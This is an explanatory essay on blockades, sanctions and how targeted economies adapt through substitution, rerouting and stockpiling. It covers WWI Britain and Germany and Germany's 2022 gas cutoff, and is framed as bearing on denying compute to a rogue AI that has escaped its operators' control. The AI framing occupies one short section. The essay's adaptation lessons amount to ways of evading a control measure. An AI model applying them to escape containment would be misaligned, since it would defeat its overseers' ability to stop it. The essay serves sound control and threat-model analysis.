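# Blockades, sanctions and resource denial: how targets adapt, and what this suggests about denying computing power to an AI

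## What is a resource denial campaign?

Resource denial means weakening an opponent by depriving it of something it needs, rather than by fighting its forces. The resource may be food, fuel, metal, machine parts, credit or export income. Governments have done this to one another for centuries, and the basic reasoning has changed little. Only combat can take away the weapons an army already has, but the weapons it will have next year depend on farms, factories, railways and foreign suppliers. An attacker who can reach those can weaken the army in advance.

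That reasoning applies only if the conflict lasts long enough for lost production to matter. In a war that one side can win in six weeks, the loser's steel output matters little. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) draws on eight case studies from 1688 to the end of apartheid. It associates attacks on an economy mainly with wars of attrition, where neither side can win quickly and the winner is whoever can bear losses for longer.

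### The four tools

A blockade is the use of force, usually naval, to stop goods from reaching or leaving a territory, as when British warships cut off Germany's seaborne trade in the First World War. Bombing of production destroys factories, fuel plants or railways inside the territory. In 1943, American aircraft attacked the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt because every kind of German military vehicle needed bearings. An embargo is a legal ban on selling a good to a target or buying one from it. From the late 1940s, the United States and its allies banned sales of munitions and equipment with military uses to communist countries. Financial and trade sanctions are wider legal limits on trade, finance or services. The United Nations used them to try to block Rhodesia's exports and its access to foreign credit, so that the white minority would give up power.

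These terms overlap. An embargo is one kind of sanction, and even a threat can count as one, since the definition by Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors, which *International Economic Sanctions* repeats, includes the "withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations". Economic warfare means attacking the supply chains behind an enemy's fighting power, by blockade, bombing or trade control. Scholars disagree about how to distinguish it from sanctions. Broadberry and Harrison distinguish them by the means used, so an armed attack on an economy is economic warfare and a peacetime legal ban is a sanction. The political scientist Robert Pape distinguishes them by purpose, which matters more for judging results.

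Any of these tools can cut off either supplies or money. In the American Civil War, the Union navy began by stopping the Confederacy's exports, so that the South could not earn money for the war. Later it turned to stopping imports of munitions, ships and manufactured goods. By the two world wars, blockades were meant mainly to stop imports.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

An attacker may want to reduce what the target can do, change the target's mind, or deter it before it acts. Each aim requires different evidence of success, and much of the dispute over whether sanctions "work" comes from failing to distinguish between these aims.

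Reducing the target's means does not require its agreement. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) says economic warfare should be measured by the change in military production. By that measure, a campaign succeeds to the extent that the enemy has fewer shells or less fuel than it would otherwise have had, whatever its leaders think.

Coercion means changing the target's mind, so its success depends entirely on what the target's leaders decide. The attacker makes a demand and promises to lift the pressure once the target complies. Pape points out that an embargo cannot coerce anyone if it stays in place whatever the target does, because the target has nothing to gain by giving way. He counts coercion as successful only if the target concedes a significant part of the demand, does so after the pressure or the threat of it began, and no other explanation for the concession, such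 as an invading army, is more credible.

The First World War blockade of Germany shows that a campaign can succeed militarily but fail as a sanction. The Allies intended it both to weaken the German army and to make the German people suffer until they forced a surrender. Pape counts it as a military success because it contributed to Germany's defeat. He counts it as a failed sanction because it produced no popular pressure on the government, which gave up only when it saw that its military position was hopeless. "No popular pressure" is probably too strong, since Broadberry and Harrison attribute the surrender partly to civilian exhaustion, to which the blockade and Germany's own mobilisation both contributed. But hunger did not make the government surrender while it still believed it could win.

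A resource denial campaign can weaken a country without making its government concede, because the government decides who goes short. It usually protects its army, officials and supporters first. Whatever the attacker targets, the burden ends up on ordinary people, who have the least say over policy. Broadberry and Harrison call this the displacement effect. Even severe hardship may therefore not reach anyone who could end it by conceding. Meanwhile the civilian economy wears down, and in a long war this eventually weakens the army too.

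### Denial and punishment

Pape had drawn a related distinction between punishment and denial in his study of air power. Punishment means hurting the population or the civilian economy until the government would rather give in than let the pain continue. Denial means reducing the opponent's chance of getting what it is fighting for, usually territory, until it sees no point in continuing. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape looked back on the forty air campaigns he had examined and found that punishment had rarely if ever worked and that most successful coercion had come through denial. Even then, coercion usually took nearly as long, and cost nearly as much, as fighting to a finish.

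His example is Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed military and industrial targets across much of North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South, without success. In 1972 a very similar campaign brought the North to the negotiating table, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. The difference was that the North had switched from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to hinder, to a conventional invasion, which American aircraft and South Vietnamese troops together could stop.

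Pape uses "denial" to mean persuading an opponent that it cannot win, whereas resource denial means taking inputs from the opponent. It may persuade through punishment, through denial in Pape's sense, or through neither. For example, cutting off a city's food is punishment if the army keeps eating, while cutting off fuel is denial in Pape's sense if the tanks stop before they reach their objective. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) argued that the key to success is attacking the enemy's military strategy, not its economy, so he would expect a resource campaign to coerce only where the strategy depends on the resource.

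Air University's *Bombing to Win*, an essay with the same title as the book, disputes his account. It argues that coercion is supposed to bring surrender before total defeat, and that Germany surrendered in 1945 only after total defeat, so neither denial nor punishment coerced it. This is a fair point about persuasion, but it doesn't settle how far bombing reduced what the German army could do.

### Deterrence

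If deterrence works, it works before anyone has lost anything. After 1918 the founders of the League of Nations, the international body set up to keep the peace, hoped that the threat of another blockade would restrain aggressors. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, says that this worked against small states and cites Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925. Pape argues instead that Yugoslavia backed down in response to an Italian military threat, and that in the Greek case the League's council had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration. Harrison also thinks that an economic threat needs military strength behind it, so the two accounts partly agree. They leave little evidence that the economic threat deterred anyone by itself.

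Threatening a great power with economic pressure could provoke it to attack. Economic pressure works more slowly than military action, so a government that expects to be weakened over several years has a reason to fight now, while it is still at full strength. Harrison argues that the Axis leaders took the threat of sanctions in roughly this way, as a sign that their opponents were economically strong but militarily unready. Other governments planned around the danger. German leaders feared a British blockade, so in 1911 they changed their war plan to leave the Netherlands neutral and keep a trade route open, and they went to war in 1914 despite the risk.

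### The belief that complex economies are fragile

Many of the hopes for resource denial go back to a belief about how modern economies behave. Its best-known proponent was Jan (or Ivan) Bloch, a Warsaw banker who spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The English abridgement, *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), opens with a long interview in which he lays out the argument.

Bloch said that the future of war was "not fighting, but famine". Magazine rifles and smokeless powder had made attack across open ground so deadly that armies would dig in and neither could defeat the other. War would then become a contest of endurance between whole societies, and he thought modern societies had very little endurance. Germany bought two and a half months' supply of wheat from Russia every year and would lose it on the first day of a war with Russia. Mobilisation would take at least half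 of the able-bodied workers from German farms, so the home harvest would fall as well. The army would need the railways that industrial cities depended on for food. Securities would lose a quarter to half of their value, governments would be unable to borrow and would print money, and prices would climb. He put the cost of feeding the soldiers of the five continental powers at £4 million a day. Hungry people in the industrial districts, where socialism was already strong, would eventually turn against their rulers.

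Bloch also ranked the powers by how well they could hold out. He put Russia first because it was "not so highly organised" as its neighbours and grew more grain than it ate. Britain grew only enough grain for three months' bread a year, and he compared it to a besieged fortress. He thought a single enemy cruiser on a trade route would raise British food prices enormously.

Others reached similar views. The journalist Norman Angell, whose 1910 book sold two million copies, expected factories cut off from materials and markets to close and throw their workers into poverty. The economist Robert Giffen worried about credit, on which world trade depended. According to Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, they all pictured the economy as a long chain of suppliers in which a shock to one part would spread to all the others and grow on the way. Bloch concluded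 that no sane government would start a great war. But Maurice Hankey, a naval officer who advised the British government on defence, took the same picture to mean that a blockade could win a war against Germany, and that the threat of one might prevent it.

The fragility thesis is that if an attacker cuts a complex economy off from trade, or destroys one essential part of it, the damage will spread until the whole economy collapses, and that more complex economies will collapse sooner. Planners relied on the same idea when they looked for a bottleneck, meaning one product or site on which much else appears to depend. This was the argument for bombing Schweinfurt. Every campaign since 1914 is some test of how quickly economies collapse and which countries collapse first. Bloch also expected a long stalemate with mounting strain, and he saw that mobilisation would damage farming. A country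 that is exhausted after four years of blockade and heavy fighting supports that part of his forecast, but not the idea of sudden collapse. The economist Mancur Olson later argued almost the reverse of the fragility thesis, that rich and complex economies are the hardest to deprive of any one thing.

### How targets adapt

Broadberry and Harrison found that targets adapted, and rarely gave in or suffered the intended damage. Attackers have often assumed that those were the only two possible outcomes. Seven forms of adaptation come up repeatedly.

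Some adaptations need no outside help. Substitution means meeting a need with another input, another product, or less of the missing one. Under submarine attack in the First World War, the British ate more bread and potatoes and less meat and sugar, without losing nutrition. Reallocation means moving a scarce input from less valued uses to more valued ones. In peacetime, Britain's merchant fleet carried many goods that nobody needed in a war, so strict controls allowed a much smaller fleet to bring in the essentials. Stockpiling delays shortages, as Germany's large stocks did after May 1944, when Allied bombers began to hit its synthetic fuel plants, which made liquid fuel from coal. Reconstitution means restoring lost capacity by repair, dispersal or new building. The Germans could rebuild their fuel plants faster than the Allies had thought.

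Other responses bring supplies in from abroad. Smuggling moves goods past the attacker in secret, often by transshipment, which means routing them through a third country to hide or change their origin or destination. Trade through third countries can also be legal. In 1914 and 1915 German trade moved to Dutch and Swedish routes, as the treaties of the time allowed. A target with a strong army can also seize new sources. Hitler said in 1939, "I need the Ukraine, so that no one is able to starve us again," a remark Harrison quotes from the historical literature.

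The last response is to strike first, or to widen an existing war, before the losses mount. Broadberry and Harrison classify Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 as this kind of response.

A target that sees the attack coming can make most of these adaptations in advance, so a blockade may have effects before it begins. In the 1930s, Germany, Italy and Japan all tried to become self-sufficient. They eliminated the imports they could most easily do without, and were left depending on those they could not replace at any price, such as oil. All seven forms of adaptation also use resources, and an economy that seems unharmed may be using up reserves it will need later.

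### Why the question now comes up for AI

AI models are software that developers train and run on physical machines, mainly specialised chips in data centres. The processing power of these machines is called compute. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and is no longer under their control. It would still need chips to run on, so some people propose stopping it by cutting off its compute. This would be a resource denial campaign against a piece of software.

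## Why does an economy that loses an essential input usually keep working?

Mancur Olson rejected the fragility thesis's assumption that some goods are essential, arguing that only certain uses of goods are. He made this argument first in a 1962 article on the choice of bombing targets in Germany and then in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*, a 1963 book on British food supplies.

### Olson's argument

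Even food, which seems the clearest case of an essential good, is only partly essential. People in a rich country eat more than they need to stay alive, and they also brew grain into beer and feed it to cattle. Olson wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury" (quoted in Harrison, 2022, *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson*).

People and firms buy more of a good until a little extra is no longer worth its price. The last dollar a person spends on food is therefore worth about as much to them as the last dollar they spend on anything else, even though the first few dollars' worth keeps them alive. When an attacker removes a tenth of the supply, the target decides which uses to give up, and it gives up the ones it values least.

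The rest of the economy then adjusts. As the good becomes scarce, its price rises or the government rations it, and workers, land and machines shift from other work to producing more of it or making substitutes. This replaces a severe shortage of one good with mild shortages of many, and people lose mostly what they can most easily postpone or do without. The target's loss, as Harrison puts it, is the cost of adapting, which is generally less than the value of all the activities that used the missing good.

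Olson therefore criticised planners who chose targets with input-output tables, a method associated with the economist Wassily Leontief. These tables list how much of each product every industry uses per unit of output. A planner who treats those amounts as fixed is assuming that industries can't substitute one input for another, and will conclude that losing any one input would cripple the economy. One of Olson's examples was ball bearings, which German firms had been using in many places where plain bearings would do.

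### The arithmetic

How much an economy loses depends on how easily it can replace the input and on how much of it disappears. Economists often describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The version below has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y=\left(\alpha^{1/\sigma}E^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

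Here Y is total output, E is the quantity of the input under attack, and X is the quantity of all other inputs, such as labour and machinery. Alpha (α) is the attacked input's share of total costs before the attack. Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the attacked input's price rises by 1% relative to other inputs, users cut their relative use of it by about σ per cent.

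Suppose the input makes up 4% of costs. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, used that share for gas, oil and coal together in the German economy. If output starts at 1, X stays the same and a fraction e of the input is left, the formula simplifies to:

$$Y=\left(\alpha\,e^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+1-\alpha\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

A 30% cut makes e equal to 0.7, and an elasticity of 0.1 makes the inner exponent −9. 0.7 to the power −9 is about 24.8. Multiplying by 0.04 and adding 0.96 gives about 1.95. The outer exponent is −1/9, and 1.95 to that power is about 0.93, so output falls by about 7%.

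If the elasticity is exactly 0, the economy must use its inputs in fixed proportions. Output then falls by the full 30%, however small the input's share of costs, because 30% of the other inputs would sit idle. If the elasticity is 1, output falls by only 1.4%. The table shows how much output falls for cuts of different sizes.

| Share of the input lost | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
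| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 7% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 4% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 26% | 9% |

Even a very small ability to substitute makes a large difference when the cut is moderate. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, an economy that loses 30% of an input avoids more than three quarters of the loss it would suffer if it could not substitute at all. But this protection almost disappears when the cut is deep. Raising the cut from 30% to 90% triples the loss of input but makes the loss of output about twelve times as large. Stopping a third of an opponent's fuel therefore does much less than a third of the damage that stopping all of it would do.

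A slow campaign loses much of its effect because elasticities grow with time. A factory cannot switch a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may be able to within a year. Bachmann and colleagues cite a survey of several hundred estimates in which the average elasticity for energy is about 0.22 within a year and 0.58 after that. In the table, a 90% cut causes a loss of 86% when the elasticity is 0.1, but 26% when it is 0.5.

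The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes the elasticity is the same however deep the cut, and Bachmann and colleagues warn that the elasticity is very hard to measure for large changes. The figures for a 90% cut are therefore much less certain than those for a 10% cut.

### Britain under U-boat attack

Britain looked very vulnerable to a food blockade in 1917. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) estimates that before the war Britain produced 35% of the food it needed, compared with 80% in Germany. By the end of 1916, the German navy believed that its submarines could sink up to 600,000 tons of shipping a month and that this would starve Britain out of the war within six months. In February 1917 it began sinking merchant ships without warning. Worldwide sinkings peaked in April at about 881,000 tons, well above 600,000.

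Part of the British response was military. From May 1917 merchant ships crossed in convoys with naval escorts. A convoy was about as hard to find in the Atlantic as a single ship, and its escorts could fight back. By the end of the war 16,693 ships had sailed in convoy, and U-boats had torpedoed only 0.61% of them while they were with their convoys. Monthly sinkings fell below 300,000 tons by September, and from May 1918 new ships, many of them American, more than replaced the losses.

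The other part was substitution, and most of it had little to do with food. Britain bought more from North America and less from Australasia, South America and Asia, so each ship made more voyages. Extra dock workers unloaded ships faster. The government discouraged inessential imports, and total imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917. Firms had also largely stopped building. Before the war, Britain's stock of houses, factories and equipment grew by an average of £77 million a year, after allowing for wear. In 1916 it shrank by £28 million. Building fewer houses reduced the need for bulky imports of timber and iron, which left more room on ships for grain. The U-boat campaign therefore partly harmed people who would have lived in those houses years later.

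Britain's food supplies hardly suffered during the First World War. According to figures in Harrison's lecture notes, *World War I* (2019), the country imported only about 6% fewer calories in 1918 than in an average year from 1909 to 1913. Farmers ploughed up pasture, because an acre of grain or potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grazing, and the government guaranteed them minimum prices for five years. Mills turned more of each grain into flour, brewers received less grain, and a subsidy kept bread cheap. The government approved sugar rationing in June 1917, and national rationing of other foods followed in July 1918. By then the state was buying and selling 85% of what people ate.

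In 1918 the British ate 38% less meat per head than before the war, but 7% more bread and flour. Broadberry and Vonyó measure the population in "men" with standard needs, counting a child as a fraction of an adult, and set the requirement at 3,300 calories a day per "man". Average consumption stayed above that level even in the worst years.

Olson attributed much of the U-boat campaign's failure to substitution. That seems right, but Britain's total imports also fell by only about 16% between 1916 and 1917, and they would have fallen further without convoys and new ships. Britain also drew on some reserves that it could use only once. The 1918 harvest was so large partly because farmers were ploughing grassland that had built up fertility over many years.

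Britain faced a harder test in the Second World War. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to about half their rate in the war's first nine months, yet Harrison reports that calories per person stayed roughly constant throughout the war. Home production rose substantially, but not enough to replace all the lost imports. The government never rationed bread or potatoes, the main sources of calories, during the war.

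### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was importing about 55% of its gas from Russia. It had no terminal of its own for liquefied gas, which arrives by ship. German politicians had to decide whether to stop buying Russian gas, and economists tried to predict what would happen if Germany did.

On 7 March Bachmann and colleagues forecast that a complete stop would cost 0.5% to 3% of GDP, the total value of what the country produces. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only about 5 percentage points of consumption, leaving a gap of 50%. Power stations could close 20 points of that gap by burning coal, so households, services and industry would have to manage with 30% less gas. With an elasticity of 0.1, below most published estimates, their simplified model gave a loss of 2.2% of GDP. A more detailed model covering 40 countries and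 30 industries gave only 0.2% to 0.3%.

Businesses and trade unions expected much worse, and studies they paid for forecast losses of 6% to 12%. Michael Hüther, who heads an industry-funded institute, warned that unemployment would rise by 2.5 to 3 million people. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

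Many people feared a cascade. Without gas there would be less glass, so there would be fewer bottles, less medicine and worse hospital care. Bloch had pictured the economy the same way, with wheat as the missing input.

The industrialists were often right that their own plants could not replace a lost input, but an economy as a whole can still find substitutes. If a glassworks cannot run without gas, its customers can buy foreign glass or use another material, and firms that need less gas can expand. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms that cannot substitute at all can add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1.

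Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia began to cut supplies in June 2022 and stopped deliveries through the main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares the forecasts with what happened. Two of the three economists had helped to write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. They found that gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 was 20% below the average for the same months of 2019 to 2021. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

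If industry needed gas in fixed proportion to its output, a 26% cut in its gas would have reduced output by about 26%. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper did produce almost 20% less, but the losses did not cascade, and production in the rest of industry fell only slightly. Making ammonia takes a great deal of gas, so BASF made less of it at its main German site and used ammonia from its plants abroad and from other suppliers, in effect importing the gas in another form.

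GDP figures alone cannot test the forecast, because nobody knows how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas. Moll and colleagues use another check. When users cannot replace a scarce input, they bid up its price until it takes a much larger share of all spending. The size of that increase therefore reveals how hard substitution was. The loss is approximately:

$$\text{loss}\approx\left(s+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta s\right)\times\left|\ln(1-c)\right|$$

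Here s is gas's share of national spending before the cut, Δs is the rise in that share, c is the fraction of gas imports lost, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the share rises from 1.2% to 4.8% after a 30% cut, the loss is about 1%. Gas's share of German spending did roughly quadruple, from about 1% to about 4%. This supports the lower forecasts, but the method leaves out the further damage when consumers with high gas bills spend less on other things. Moll and colleagues call that omission probably the biggest gap in the original analysis.

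### Was it substitution or luck?

Critics have offered several other explanations for Germany's escape, of which the best known is mild weather. The winter was slightly colder than the average of the previous four, but 2022 as a whole was a little milder than the long-term trend. Moll and colleagues calculate that this mildness explains less than 13% of that year's fall in gas use. Still, a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 terawatt-hours to demand, or some 6% of a normal year's use.

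Replacement imports matter much more. The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of earlier consumption, and extra gas from Norway, the United States and elsewhere made up 33%. Germany also put more gas into storage, so it still had to use less, but it never faced anything close to the full loss. Buying from someone else is also a form of substitution, and it moved part of the shortage to other buyers, whom Europeans outbid for shiploads of liquefied gas. A country under an effective blockade could not have bought replacements this way. *Substitutes Are Everywhere*, a 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also gives the German government some credit for finding new supplies and building up reserves.

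Some of those reserves were Russian gas, and sceptics argued that Germany got through the winter only because it had kept importing from Russia until August. Moll and colleagues answer that Germany bought about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August and had about 160 in storage when the winter ended. If Russian imports had stopped in April and nothing else had changed, its stores would still have been about a quarter full. That seems a reasonable answer, although an earlier cutoff would also have raised prices sooner.

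Subsidies moved part of the cost from gas users to taxpayers. They could also have removed the incentive to save gas, but their design largely preserved it. The government paid each household according to 80% of its past use, whatever it used now. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and saw its price rise from 5 to 25 cents would have received €1,040 towards a bill of €2,500, and would still have cut its bill by 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it saved. A price cap at 12 cents would have reduced that saving by more than half. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecasters were right but thinks good policy was key, because they assumed in their models that governments leave prices and incentives in place, which governments often do not do.

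GDP also leaves out some of the harm. A country that pays much more for imported gas becomes poorer even if its factories produce as much as before, and German real wages fell sharply in 2022. The episode is strong evidence against the idea of a cascade but weaker evidence about deep cuts, because Germany had to reduce its use of a cheap input by only a fifth and could still buy from the rest of the world.

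### When substitution fails

Olson expected attacks on an economy to fail mainly when the target was wealthy and when it lost only part of its supply. An economy that already uses an input only where it is vital has no low-value uses left to give up. Poor countries often begin a war in this position. Several countries that entered the Second World War nearly self-sufficient in food had more trouble feeding their people than Britain did, and Harrison attributes this partly to their poverty. A long war can push a rich country into the same position. Olson's example was German fuel in 1944, when bombing cut synthetic oil output below what Germany was using after losing its Romanian supply.

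Adaptation can also come too late. An economy that could replace an input within two years may still lose a battle next month because it lacks that input. An attacker therefore gains most by cutting supply deeply and suddenly when the target has little stockpiled.

Reallocation also needs working links between the parts of an economy. People have to learn, from prices or a competent ministry, where the scarce input is worth most, and be able to move it there. Railways carried much of this traffic in the wars of the twentieth century, and damage to the railways could stop many substitutions at once. Weak links can do similar harm without any bombing. Harrison notes that during the First World War, Britain could feed itself from thousands of miles away, while Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey struggled to get food from their own farmers a few miles outside the cities.

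## How did goods reach blockaded Germany through neutral countries?

Within a week of war breaking out in August 1914, the Allies had driven German merchant ships off the oceans. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020), Germany had about 1,500 merchant ships. The Allies captured 245, 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. But Germany could still trade overseas through its neutral neighbours, using neutral ships.

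The Royal Navy had decided in 1913 on a distant blockade. Mines, torpedoes, submarines and coastal guns made it too dangerous to wait outside German harbours, so British ships instead patrolled the entrances to the North Sea, in the English Channel and in the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. Most of the ships they met there were neutral and sailing to neutral ports, and the law determined whether a patrol could stop them.

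### What the navy could seize

Britain at first largely followed the Declaration of London, a 1909 agreement on naval war that no state had ratified. The declaration divided goods into three classes. A navy could seize absolute contraband, such as arms and munitions, on its way to the enemy, even on a ship bound for a neutral port. It could seize conditional contraband, such as food, fuel and clothing, only if the goods were meant for the enemy's government or forces and the ship was not bound for a neutral port. It could never seize free goods, which included ores, cotton and fertiliser. American grain bound for Rotterdam was therefore safe from seizure, even if a barge then took it up the Rhine to Germany.

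On 20 August 1914, the British government gave itself the power to seize such food. Its lawyers relied on reports that the German state had taken over the country's food supply, which would have made all food going to Germany government food. *Neutrality in the balance* (Kruizinga, 2005) notes that the reports were false. After the United States objected, Britain partly retreated on 29 October. It would let contraband through to a named merchant in a neutral country, but would seize goods shipped "to order", meaning the shipper had not yet settled on a buyer. After that, a German importer mainly needed a neutral merchant who would put his name on the papers.

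### The trade figures

New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million in 1913–14 to $5.8 million in 1914–15. Its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million, which almost exactly made up the difference. Broadberry and Vonyó reproduce figures that show how the neutrals' own exports shifted.

| Share of exports going to Germany | 1911–13 average | 1915 | 1916 | 1918 |
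|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 29.5% | 49.7% | 58.7% | 43.4% |
| Sweden | 21.5% | 36.9% | 28.1% | 21.7% |
| Norway | 17.0% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Netherlands | 49.2% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 39.9% |

Much of Germany's trade moved to Scandinavia, and the Dutch share fell. British officials had expected the Netherlands to be the main problem because they assumed that only Dutch ports were large enough to handle the trade. The Netherlands was still a very important supplier. In the first half of 1916 it sent Germany about 5 million gold marks' worth of food a day, which may have been as much as 28.5% of German imports by value.

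Some cargoes were sent to neutral countries with little disguise. In late 1914 British patrols stopped the Swedish steamer *Kim* and three other ships carrying American meat and lard to Denmark. Strøm (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, reports that the tins met German army standards and that the shipments were more than twenty times Denmark's pre-war imports of such goods. But the British had no firm proof that the German army was the buyer, and a prize court, which rules on captured ships and cargoes, did not condemn the shipments until the following summer. Other goods passed through two neutral countries. Norway's exports of calcium carbide to the Netherlands rose from 1,400 tons in 1914 to 12,000 in 1915, and at least some of that probably went on to Germany.

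### Why British traders took part

In the first six months of the war, the share of British exports going to the northern neutrals (the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden) doubled. Their share of British re-exports (foreign goods that British merchants sold on) tripled. British firms were therefore helping to supply Germany while the British navy blockaded it.

German demand had pushed up prices in neutral markets, and British exporters could sell there legally if they had a licence. The licensing committee was understaffed and assumed that exporters were checking their customers, but most were not. A licence also made the sale look officially approved. Eyre Crowe, who ran the Foreign Office's Contraband Department, complained that Britain was "freely giving licences to export to practically all neutral countries". When a member of parliament asked in March 1915 for the total value of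 these licensed exports, the government replied that working it out would be too laborious (Hansard, 1915).

Ministers also disagreed about whether to stop the trade. The Board of Trade and the Treasury feared for the economy, which had just been through a financial crisis and had to pay for the war. This weakened Britain's position with other countries. In a protest note reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*, the United States insisted that a blockade must apply equally to the ships of all nations.

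### The order of March 1915

Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915. Britain responded on 11 March with an order allowing its navy to stop all goods going to or from Germany. The order removed most of the legal difficulty, but officials still had to show where a cargo would end up.

That required the ship's manifest (its list of cargo), the names of the sender and buyer, and some knowledge of the buyer's business. The American government kept manifests secret for 30 days after sailing, and the Scandinavian governments stopped publishing trade figures. The transatlantic telegraph could not carry all the reports the British government wanted, so many came by fast mail steamer and arrived shortly before the cargoes. From January to March 1915, officials examined 341 merchant ships in Orkney and Shetland and detained 16. From the beginning of March to mid-May,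 cruisers intercepted 340 ships, and officials detained six.

The order even increased British exports for a time. It nearly doubled the number of licence applications, and the War Trade Department, less than a month old, cleared the backlog by approving all of them.

### Trusts and trade associations

Neutral governments could not openly help Britain without angering Germany, and the Dutch government had also signed a treaty that kept traffic on the Rhine free. In November 1914, Dutch merchants and shipping companies got around this by setting up a private company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust. Because the trust was private, the treaty did not bind it. Importers who used it promised that their goods were for use in the Netherlands, and the trust guaranteed this to Britain.

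Switzerland had a similar body, the S.S.S., which Driscoll (1968) describes. Danish business associations and Norwegian trade groups made comparable agreements. Sweden's prime minister, Hjalmar Hammarskjöld, forbade Swedish firms to make such agreements. He could do this because Allied supplies for Russia crossed Sweden. From May 1915 he let those supplies through only if the Allies allowed an equal quantity of goods into Sweden, which Swedish traders could then sell to anyone.

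A trust had to know its members' customers and be able to punish cheats. The Danish Industrial Council found in 1915 that some member firms ignored its promises. *Danish Exports*, a January 1916 press report in Papers Past, describes traders who thought the agreement did not bind them because Britain had obtained it by threats. Others sent goods to Germany from Denmark through Sweden, or from Sweden through Denmark. The Dutch agreement left out some goods, including tea and coffee, so merchants could legally re-export them.

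### Rationing the neutrals

At an Allied conference in June 1915, France proposed limiting neutral countries' imports to pre-war levels. Officials could then add up what a country had already received and stop anything above its normal needs, without having to prove that a particular sack of coffee was going to Germany.

British cocoa exports to the Netherlands show how much a ration could cut. *Science and the Great War* gives them as 1,121,415 lb in December 1913 and 7,232,806 lb in December 1914, and believed that much of the increase went on to Germany. Suppose Britain had set the ration for December 1914 at the level of the previous December:

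$$7{,}232{,}806-1{,}121{,}415=6{,}111{,}391\ \text{lb}$$

A ration based on pre-war imports would have stopped about 84% of the shipments. If Dutch merchants had then sold a quarter of the ration to Germany, leaving their own customers short, about 280,000 lb would have reached Germany, or 4% of what Britain had shipped. In a memorandum printed in *Nelson's history of the war*, the British government conceded that rising prices tempted neutral importers to do this, but thought that the amounts could not be large. These figures support that view, as long as the ration covers every supplier and the pre-war figure does not already include goods for Germany.

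Officials needed reliable pre-war statistics, running totals of arrivals from all countries, and a trade body to share out the ration. The memorandum warned that without such a body, German agents might buy the whole ration, and Britain would then have to either exceed the limit or deprive genuine neutral customers.

Rationing did little about goods that the neutrals produced themselves. Denmark sold Britain and Germany a combined total of about 90,000 tons of butter in both 1914 and 1915, but Germany's share rose from 4,662 tons to 26,181 while Britain's fell from 84,129 to 63,611. Britain could have restricted the imported fodder that Danish cows ate, but it would have risked losing its own supply of Danish butter and bacon. A Danish negotiator agreed in 1915 to keep farm exports to Britain at pre-war levels, but his government rejected the deal because it feared Germany.

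### Coal, blacklists and certificates

Britain had more power over ships than over farms, because steamers needed coal. From October 1915, the owners of neutral ships bound for Scandinavia had to guarantee that their cargoes were not for the enemy. If Britain found that an owner had broken this guarantee, it blacklisted him and refused his ships coal. The system relied on the Admiralty's records of ship movements, which were much better than its records of cargoes. It worked less well against owners who could get coal elsewhere, and it could not prevent the resale of cargo after unloading.

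Under the navicert system, a British consular officer inspected the cargo in the exporting country before the voyage and issued a certificate that let it pass the patrols. Honest shippers avoided long delays, and officials had more time to investigate the buyer. But the certificate was only as reliable as the information about that buyer, and a merchant could still break his promise once the goods had landed.

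These controls reduced the trade. In February 1916 Britain created a Ministry of Blockade to run them, and by that autumn it had persuaded the Dutch to limit their food exports to Germany. The minister, Robert Cecil, told parliament in March 1917 that no substantial quantity of overseas goods had reached Germany for some months. That was probably an overstatement. Lord Sydenham reminded the House of Lords in 1923 that it had received similar assurances in 1915 and 1916 (Hansard, 1923).

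### What changed when America joined the war

The United States entered the war in April 1917, and from July it placed an almost total trade embargo on the Netherlands. It also adopted blacklists, coal controls and import rationing. The table compares American exports to Germany's neutral neighbours for years running from June to June.

| American exports, $ million | 1915–16 | 1917–18 | Change |
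|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 55.9 | 5.0 | −91% |
| Netherlands | 97.5 | 6.4 | −93% |
| Sweden | 52.0 | 4.1 | −92% |
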